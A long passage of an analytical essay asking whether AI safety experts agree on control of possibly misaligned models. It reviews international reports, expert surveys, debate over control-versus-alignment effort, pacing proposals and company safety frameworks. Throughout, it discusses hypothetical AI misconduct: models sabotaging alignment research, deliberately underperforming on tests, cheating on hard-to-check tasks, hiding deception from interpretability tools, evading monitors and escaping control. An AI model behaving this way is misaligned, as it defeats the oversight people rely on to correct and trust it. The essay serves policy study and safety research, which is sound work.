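These changes are only weak evidence that experts are losing confidence in control. Most of the individual contributors in 2026 were not on the 2025 list. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, where the field of AI control began, contributed to the first edition but not the second. The wording may have changed because the evidence changed, because different people commented on the drafts, or because someone wanted a shorter chapter. A published vote or a record of objections would have helped to distinguish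 between these explanations.

### The report on agents leaves out misaligned agents

The companion report on managing the risks of AI agents sets out ten principles, including giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task, keeping logs that let people reconstruct what it did, making sure people can stop it, and having a person review consequential actions. The report looked for principles that several companies or governments had independently adopted or recommended, and treated such overlap as a sign of convergence.

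If Google, Alibaba and the Singapore government all arrive at the same rule about agents' access, the rule is probably sensible. But the method records what organisations do or recommend, and an organisation can adopt a safeguard that doesn't work very well. For example, every major framework in the companion report includes some form of human review, but Anthropic and Perplexity have both told the US government that users get tired of approving actions and begin to click through without looking. Casper and Mindermann themselves write that the evidence behind the ten principles varies considerably in maturity.

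Near its end, the companion report says that its safeguards address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it and effectively pursues misaligned goals. Control in the narrow sense exists to handle that last case. Some of the ten principles would still help with such an agent, especially the rule that it must not be able to tamper with its own off-switch. But the report does not show a consensus on how to control a misaligned system, because it explicitly sets that problem aside.

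### Why the two international reports don't confirm each other

The 2026 International AI Safety Report is a better guide to the strength of the evidence because its purpose was to review that evidence. The report concluded that monitoring works against many unintentional harms but less well against attackers who adapt to it. The Singapore contributors reached much the same conclusion.

This is mostly the same assessment appearing twice, rather than confirmation from a second international group. The Singapore paper began as a draft based partly on the International AI Safety Report, and it cites the report throughout. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, and Stuart Russell, one of its senior advisers, both sat on the Singapore steering committee.

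The repetition still has some value. More than 100 people, including employees of companies that would benefit from a more confident statement, had the chance to object to the cautious parts of the Singapore text, and those parts stayed in. If experts at those companies had strong evidence that their safeguards could contain a misaligned model, this would have been a natural place to present it.

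### How often experts prefer the same proposal

People can agree on a list of topics without having to choose between them. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had experts choose the AI safety proposal they preferred in each of 92 pairs, to test how often AI models would make the same choices. They estimated that humans match the experts' choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

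The 77% figure is best compared with 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. Someone who always matched the experts on 54% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 46% would also score 77%, because half of the tosses would match by luck and add 23 points. So the figure is consistent with reliable agreement on a little over half of the pairs and only chance agreement on the rest. In reality the agreement is probably spread more evenly, with some pairs easier than others.

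The 77% figure is also approximate, representing about 71 matches out of 92 pairs. If the estimate rested on one judgement per pair, chance alone could easily move it by nine points in either direction.

The 77% figure measures how often people comparing the same two proposals preferred the same one, which depends heavily on how the proposals were paired. Agreement would have been close to 100% if each pair had contained one excellent proposal and one hopeless one, and close to 50% if the two had been almost equally good. So 77% is not a general level of agreement in AI safety, and it can't be compared directly with the 98% from the 2023 survey. An expert could be among the 98% who want companies to monitor their systems and still disagree with a colleague about which of two monitoring projects deserves the money.

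The figure doesn't show whether the experts are right, either. The labels are opinions about proposals, and finding out which proposal was better would require carrying out both and comparing the results. The figure also doesn't show how good the experts thought the proposals were, since someone who picks the better of two may expect neither to work.

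## Whether experts agree that control is the right aim

Researchers disagree about which approach to put first. Some would prioritize control, on the assumption that a model may be misaligned. Others would prioritize alignment, build AI systems that answer questions but don't act, or delay stronger systems until developers can show that their safeguards work. Most support more than one of these approaches, so they argue mainly about which deserves the most effort.

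The word "control" can make experts sound more united than they are. People use it in narrow and wide senses, and also for an outcome in which humanity stays in charge of its own future. Microsoft's chairman, Satya Nadella, wrote that AI is not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity and is "under human control" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for much the same outcome in *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, November 2026).

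Nearly everyone in the debate wants that outcome. But it could come from a well-aligned AI that nobody needed to contain, or from a ban on building very capable AI. So someone who calls for "human control" may have no interest in control in the narrow sense.

### Why some researchers put control first

The case for control starts from the fact that nobody can yet verify that a model is aligned. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be tested can give the same answers as one that shares its developers' aims. Control researchers argue that if developers can't tell the two apart, they should prepare for the worse one by making sure it couldn't do serious harm.

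Supporters of control mainly hope to keep models contained long enough to get useful work out of them, above all research on how to align their successors. They don't usually claim that control will hold forever.

Supporters of control also think that its progress is easier to measure. A company can have a team attack its safeguards and count how often the attacks succeed. It can repeat the test on its newest model, in the systems where that model will work, shortly before relying on it. Researchers who study alignment on today's models have to assume that their findings will apply to later ones. Sceptics reply that control has a similar problem, because a more capable model may find strategies that the attacking team never tried.

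### The argument for eight times as much alignment work

In July 2026, a safety researcher took the opposite view in an online post, arguing for about eight times as much work on alignment as on control. The argument uses the idea of a "control window", the range of abilities in which a model would be able to take over if not for control research.

The post illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that without any control research, a model needs 200 points on some scale of intelligence to take over, and that a few easy safeguards raise this to 225. The window is then 25 points wide, and further control research has to hold back models above 225. Alignment researchers have to get training methods and data right, which is hard, but they don't face an opponent looking for ways to defeat them. The post therefore predicted that the difficulty of control would grow faster than that of alignment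 as models improve.

The author also doubted that a contained model would contribute much. Safeguards might stop it from sabotaging alignment research without getting it to do that research well, whereas an aligned model would try its best without being made to.

The figure of eight came from a rough calculation. The author estimated that of some 750 full-time technical safety researchers at established organisations, about 40 work on control and about 180 on alignment, a ratio of roughly four and a half alignment researchers to one control researcher. The author's arguments suggested that extra alignment work was about four times as valuable as extra control work, but the author also doubled the value of control work because fewer people do it. That appears to leave a factor of two, which turns a ratio of a little over four to one into about eight to one.

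With 40 people working on control, a ratio of eight to one would mean 320 on alignment, 140 more than now. The author wanted the additional people to come from fields such as interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and not from control. The author also conceded that being off the ideal ratio by a factor of two would not be a terrible mistake, and the field is about that far off today by the post's estimates.

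### Why others wanted a lower ratio

Several researchers replied that the post undervalued control. One objection was that control becomes useful earlier than the post assumed. A model far too weak to take over could still sabotage alignment research or deliberately do badly on tests, and catching this early might leave its successors better aligned.

Another reply reversed the claim about opponents, arguing that training is a more dangerous adversary than the model itself, at least if developers avoid training the model against the tools they use to check it. When developers train a model to score well on some measure of good behaviour, training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour they didn't intend. Each side therefore believes the other has chosen the harder problem, and nobody has a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

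One respondent preferred a ratio of three or four to one, partly because AI companies already have commercial reasons to make their models behave as intended, so outside researchers who join in may be adding to work that would happen anyway. The post's author had not allowed for this but accepted the point, and said that if companies were already doing sixteen times as much alignment work as control work, outsiders might aim for only about five to one.

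Someone else pointed out that control also helps with models that are unreliable but not plotting anything. In their example, also hypothetical, a model cheats on 10% of the tasks that people find hard to check, and monitoring might bring this down to 2%.

A more speculative worry was that treating models as enemies could make them behave like enemies. Descriptions of strict control measures end up in the text that developers use to train later models, which might learn to act like the untrustworthy AI in those descriptions. Critics thought that a model so easily influenced would be too fragile to be useful, and that developers could reduce the risk with little effort by being straightforward with their models. The author raised the worry but did not think it was a reason to give up on control.

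Control would get 11% of the combined effort at a ratio of eight to one, and 25% at three to one. People disagreed about how to divide money and careers between the two approaches, but nobody proposed dropping either.

In the post, the critic conceded that researchers agree more on what good control work looks like than on what good alignment work looks like, because they agree more on what an attempted takeover would involve than on why an AI would become misaligned. The critic wrote that, as a result, a lot of alignment work misses the central problem. This is probably the best evidence for a consensus on control among specialists, but it is one critic's impression, and it concerns which experiments are worth running. The same critic expected control to fail before alignment does.

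### What OpenAI puts first

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) called alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and described monitoring as "an additional layer of protection". OpenAI still extended its monitoring for misalignment to all outside use in which the model operates tools, which it said required a significant amount of computing power.

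This is roughly the order that the July post recommended. It matters for anyone who cites company practice as evidence of consensus, because a company can monitor its models extensively and still expect to rely mainly on alignment for safety. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* includes among its general principles a preference for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. By that standard, advocates of control have to show that monitors improve at least as fast as the models they watch.

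### How well alignment training carries over

Putting alignment first makes sense only if training carries over to situations that developers didn't foresee. The agent that kept running to where the coin used to be is a simple example of training that didn't carry over.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. This is encouraging because giving advice about a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

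Kutasov and colleagues also tried training directly on cases like those in the test. Scores on the test improved, but results on separate audits did not. A developer who had run only the test would have concluded that the training worked. The experiments therefore support both sides, since alignment training can generalize far beyond its training cases, but a good test score doesn't show that it has.

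Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, since one shows what some training achieved on particular tests and the other describes a frequent result. Lindsey's remark is a judgement from someone close to the work, not a measured failure rate. But it is hard to dismiss because it comes from a company that trains frontier models and has good reason to want alignment training to succeed.

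This evidence weakens any claim that alignment is already reliable enough to replace control. It is less relevant to the July post's main claim, that alignment will hold up better than control as models approach the ability to take over. The experiments used older models, so they can't show how a much more capable model would respond to the same training.

### Guardrails that have no goals

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report discussed earlier, prefers a different approach. In 2025 he and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities but would not pursue goals in the world. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

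A system without goals of its own is attractive because it would have no reason to deceive its overseers or cooperate with the agent it is checking. It could in principle be a guardrail that is both strong and trustworthy, whereas developers now have to choose between weak monitors they trust and strong ones they don't.

The guardrail would still be a form of control, because the agent it constrains might be misaligned and would continue to act. The hard part is building the guardrail, since developers would have to show that training had not accidentally given it goals and that its estimates were reliable for actions unlike any it had seen.

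### What the polls asked

Recent polls of experts covered the beliefs behind the choice between control and alignment, such as how dangerous AI is and whether people could switch it off. None included a question about which should come first.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, of whom 111 responded. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give each group's average.

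| Statement | Agreed overall | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

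Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to resist.

The statement about turning AI off is the most closely related to control, and it produced one of the widest gaps between safety researchers and everyone else. Someone who strongly agrees with it will see little need for control research, because they think an off switch is enough. So some of the disagreement over whether control is the right aim is about whether control is an unsolved problem.

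Field thought that unfamiliarity with safety concepts might explain part of the gap. The least concerned respondents knew the least about these concepts, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. (The abstract gives a different figure, that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the paper's own table.) But the link between familiarity and concern is a correlation, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

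Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample in Field's survey. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme, and their averages are all consistent with a group of just seven people. The survey is useful for seeing which beliefs go together, but much less useful for estimating what safety researchers in general think.

### A poll of safety leaders

A larger survey of people who work on these risks is from February 2026. The organisers of the invitation-only 2026 Summit on Existential Security published answers from 59 attendees. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

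Despite those numbers, the respondents leaned slightly towards wanting less work on misaligned AI, with an average of -0.14 on a scale from -2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on preventing people from using AI to seize power averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more of it. When they chose up to three fields that most needed more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research.

Respondents were judging where additional effort should go, so a low score doesn't mean they thought the problem was solved or unimportant. Those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

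Critics objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared an outlook. One estimated that the invited group represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and extreme risks. The same critic said the recommended reading had emphasised the danger of people using AI to seize power, which then came top of the poll. Another listed schools of thought that the survey might have under-represented, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers.

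An organiser accepted part of this criticism but replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The organiser may well be right about the reading list, but the reply doesn't address the objection about invitations, and the survey can't support a claim about what AI safety experts in general believe.

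The written contributions to the summit are more relevant to control than the scores are. In them, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether using AI to do alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope. Control is supposed to give time mainly for that research, so anyone who thinks it is just a hope has much less reason to put control first.

### What 4,000 AI researchers worried about

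Views look different among AI researchers as a whole. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 people who had recently posted papers on AI. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer when asked what one thing most worried them about AI, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

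The 4% figure is easy to misuse because each person was asked for only one worry. A researcher who considered misalignment a serious danger but worried slightly more about jobs would not be counted. Field's 77% and this 4% can both be accurate, since someone can agree that a risk deserves concern without putting it first.

O'Donovan and colleagues collected the answers in June and July 2024 but published them in March 2026. They sent 99,516 invitations, and the final sample is about 4% of the people invited. Their stated response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey.

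Most AI researchers did not consider this problem their chief concern, which is the most important finding for the claim of consensus. The survey also put alignment and control in one category, so its results could not show which of the two any respondent had in mind.

### Can a deceptive model hide from its examiners?

In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) polled people on a belief that separates the camps, that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. CaML is a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. Among members of an online community who chose to vote, 84% agreed. A panel of 14 people was split, with answers spread widely around an average of only +0.4 on a scale from -5 to +5.

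The gap between the alarmed community voters and the unsure expert panel is weak evidence of how expertise affects opinion. CaML described most of its panel as focused on the risk of AI causing suffering on a vast scale, and a reader counted about five of the 14 members as mainly researchers on animal welfare or digital minds. Few seem to be interpretability specialists. The community voters were volunteers on a forum where many people already worry about AI.

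One panellist thought that models would learn to hide only if developers put strong training pressure on them to do so, or gave them a lot of influence over training. Another expected a continuing arms race between models and tools.

If models can hide from such tools, neither camp clearly benefits. Developers would lose one of the few ways they might verify alignment, which strengthens the case for control. But some control methods use the same tools to catch a misbehaving model, so those methods would be weaker too. People who doubt both approaches would naturally conclude that development should slow down.

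### The case for slowing down

The best argument for limiting development is that every other approach needs time. If nobody can verify alignment, and control may fail against stronger models, waiting is the only option that doesn't depend on an unproven technique. Supporters of a complete halt add that developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they can't debug it like ordinary software.

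In September 2026 this view gained some unexpected support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for slowing frontier AI, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed a slower pace or the general direction of the plan. According to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei described four kinds of international agreement, from the most feasible to the least:

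1. a ban on certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
2. tests of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
3. a speed limit on AI systems that develop better versions of themselves
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of development, or even a pause

People who support "slowing down" can want very different things. Some researchers want a halt, which neither Amodei nor Altman was calling for. Amodei argued that slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be.

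Other industry leaders rejected even this. Huamani reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely at its own pace. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that market forces made new laws unnecessary. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere objected instead that a few powerful companies in one country would be writing the rules for everyone else.

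Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, also doubts that a slowdown is possible. She told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Her objection counts against relying on a slowdown, but it doesn't refute the argument that one would be safer. It also gives people who would prefer to wait a reason to fund control in case nobody slows down.

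### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

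They also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

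That seems too harsh, because OpenAI specified that safeguards come before more capability. But until someone sets a threshold, a company could accept this principle without changing anything it does.

### Kaplan's objections to the yardstick

A limit requires a measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. This average is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely options.

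Perplexity applies to every language model and stays useful longer than ordinary tests do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed it as one good candidate among several. He also quoted a METR staff member who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing but preferred it to computing power, because much recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

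On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The first problem with a limit based on loss is that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

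Kaplan's second objection was that companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by training a model so that its loss looks worse but its abilities stay the same. The third was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

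The first objection is the strongest, because it is based on models that already exist. The third is a plausible prediction about how companies would respond. None of the three is an objection to having limits. Kaplan wanted to keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how well a model can evade monitoring.

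That last measure concerns control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, had also listed how well people oversee the actions of AI agents among three things the public should be able to track. So OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which yardstick to use, but they agree that the pace should depend partly on whether monitoring works, and both would need a trusted way to test that.

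### When experts would have to agree

An agreement to limit AI also needs a rule for when to relax the limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considered several, including expert consensus. Countries could appoint a council of AI safety experts and raise the limit on computing power for training once the council judged that the risk had fallen far enough.

Finke saw several problems with this. Governments might weigh the risks differently from the council, with some caring more about unemployment and others about systems that escape control. They might also differ in how cautious they were overall, and be reluctant to let experts decide for them. A narrower task might work better, such as judging whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems agreed in advance. But Finke warned that companies with money at stake would try to satisfy any condition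 regardless of its purpose, and that others might try to keep the limits in place after they were no longer needed.

In the end Finke recommended limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. This postpones the question of what experts would have to agree on, which is reasonable while they can't yet answer it. But it means that even under a treaty to slow down, experts would still need to find out whether particular safeguards work.

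## How to compare the companies' safety frameworks

A company that releases new models every few months can't postpone deciding what counts as safe enough, as a treaty can. The largest AI companies describe how they make that decision in their frontier safety frameworks. These documents look alike at first glance, and people cite the resemblance as evidence that the industry agrees on how to handle dangerous AI. Whether it shows agreement on control depends on what the companies promise to do about misaligned models and on why the documents are so similar.

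### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow the same five steps:

1. The company names a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as the ability to carry out major cyberattacks.
2. It sets a threshold, the level of that capability at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough.
3. It tests its models against the threshold, ideally giving them the tools and computing power that a determined user would have.
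4. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule this out, it adds safeguards.
5. It decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

OpenAI went through these steps in August 2026. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. Under OpenAI's rules, a model at the "high" level needs safeguards before release, while one at the "critical" level needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so reaching a threshold doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market.

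Setting the threshold can be the hardest step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) sets one for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reached double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if training normally becomes nine times as effective each year, it would become 81 times as effective (9 × 9), not 18. Anthropic reworded this threshold in both April and July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

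As Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that that model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

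### What twelve frameworks have in common

The most useful overview is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. METR looked for nine elements in each framework.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
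| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six companies' frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere's contains four. The count records whether an element is present, so a firm promise to stop and a heavily qualified one both count as a condition for halting.

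The companies agreed much less on misaligned models. METR also listed the dangers that each framework covers. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, but only the three from Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver list misalignment or loss of control. Magic and Microsoft cover related abilities, such as a model copying itself or acting with a high degree of autonomy.

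A framework with more of the nine elements isn't necessarily more relevant to control. Meta's framework has all nine but covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. xAI's has six, and loss of control is one of the two main risks it addresses.

### Five companies on the same points

The table below compares five companies on the points that matter most for control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. OpenAI has two relevant documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The entries for Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, describe their policies as of December 2025, and either company may have revised them since. A dash means METR's summary doesn't cover the point.

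| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025; legal framework, May 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | As of December 2025 | As of December 2025 |
| Own threshold for misalignment or loss of control? | Yes, for AI that could plausibly commit serious sabotage | Only in the legal framework | Yes, for stealth and situational awareness | No | Loss of control is a main risk category |
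| What does it trigger? | Public reports on risk and monitoring | Safeguards against misalignment, tied to cyber ability | Regular risk assessments, and more safeguards if needed | No such threshold | General conditions for halting deployment |
| Is internal deployment covered? | Yes, for the riskiest models | Yes | Yes, if "high-risk" | Only through a halt to development | No conditions for halting development |
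| What evidence is enough? | A "strong argument", as a recommendation | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | A judgement that risk is acceptable | Whether the model "uniquely" enables a threat | Mainly numerical benchmarks |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with an internal advisory group | An unnamed "governance function" | – | – |
| Do rivals' actions matter? | Yes | Yes | For misuse and security | Possibly | – |

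Anthropic and Google both have a threshold for misaligned models, but they could classify the same model differently. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on where a model is used. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate" capacity for subterfuge. Google's applies when a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out it significantly undermining human control. A very stealthy model with no access to anything important might cross Google's threshold but not Anthropic's.

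A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) called Google's definition of one new threshold "notably vague" in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, because Google doesn't explain which tests would show that a model had reached it. The reviewer thought this was arguably the most important of Google's new thresholds to get right.

OpenAI's main framework has no separate threshold of this kind. It tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, called its coverage of misalignment during internal deployment a large improvement on the previous version. But the review also noted that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. It said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI says so little about how sure it must be that those safeguards work.

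### What the thresholds trigger

Anthropic promises that when a model crosses its misalignment threshold, it will publish Risk Reports describing the model's abilities and tendencies, how the company monitors it, and the overall level of risk. It recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard by making a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It suggests that companies could support this argument with code review, monitoring, limits on what models can access, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but says it can't guarantee it.

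Google promises periodic assessments of the risk that remains after safeguards. If it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add measures such as monitoring the chain of thought. Neither company specifies how much sabotage a monitor must catch, so an outsider couldn't use either framework to determine that a monitor had failed.

Google's written policy on internal deployment is stricter than Anthropic's. Google's governance function must accept the risk before a high-risk internal deployment begins. Anthropic's policy gives it up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly. In practice, Anthropic also reviews models before internal use, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on that process.

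### What counts as enough evidence

The most demanding form of evidence in these frameworks is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. It can rest on three kinds of claim:

- inability: the model isn't capable of causing the harm
- control: safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it
- alignment: the model is unlikely to attempt it

Google requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its "critical" levels, including those for accelerating or automating AI research. Its stealth threshold is a lower, "tracked" level that doesn't require one.

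Anthropic's August Risk Report uses all three kinds of claim. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm from it would be mitigated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "very unlikely" means a 3% chance of such misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards would stop the resulting catastrophe. Even if every model misaligned in this way would otherwise cause a catastrophe, the remaining risk would be 1.2%. If a model were already known to be misaligned, the risk would be 40%. So the argument relies mostly on alignment, and Anthropic's control measures alone would give little reassurance to someone who doubts its alignment tests.

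The companies themselves have the final say on all these judgements. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic requires an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Google involves outside experts "as needed".

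### What happens if a rival goes ahead

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all allow for their competitors' behaviour, in different ways.

When deciding about misuse, Google can consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add little risk. It does not list this factor for misalignment safeguards. But for both kinds of risk, Google can treat its security as adequate if it matches the security of similar models elsewhere.

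OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk.

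Meta's test doesn't mention rivals, but it could have a similar effect. If a threshold covers only what Meta's model "uniquely" enables, it might exclude a danger that a competitor's model already poses.

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. It promises to delay development or deployment as needed in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then need a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
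- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It would then have to match or exceed their precautions.

Neither promise covers the case in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Competitive pressure would be greatest in that case, which Anthropic says looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic may then proceed, but if comparison with rivals plays a major part in its reasoning, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

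Anthropic remains free to do more than it promised. In an essay on 30 November, its chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A framework can be a poor guide to what a company will do, since the company may do more or less than the framework says.

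### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Companies revise these documents often, so a statement about "Anthropic's policy" or "Google's policy" needs a date. The last column of the table is a judgement about the effect of each change, not the company's own description.

| Revision | Change | Company's stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks | It didn't fit the definition of severe harm | Weaker |
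| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its main security standard must stop | The relevant dangers depended little on insiders stealing a model | Weaker |
| Google, September 2025 | Sharpened the definitions of its critical levels | To address risks in proportion to their severity | Reworded |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Replaced its promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards; added Risk Reports | Pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in front | Weaker promise, more disclosure |
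| Google, April 2026 | Added "tracked" levels and raised its security standard for misuse | To capture significant risks that arise below the critical levels | Mostly stronger |
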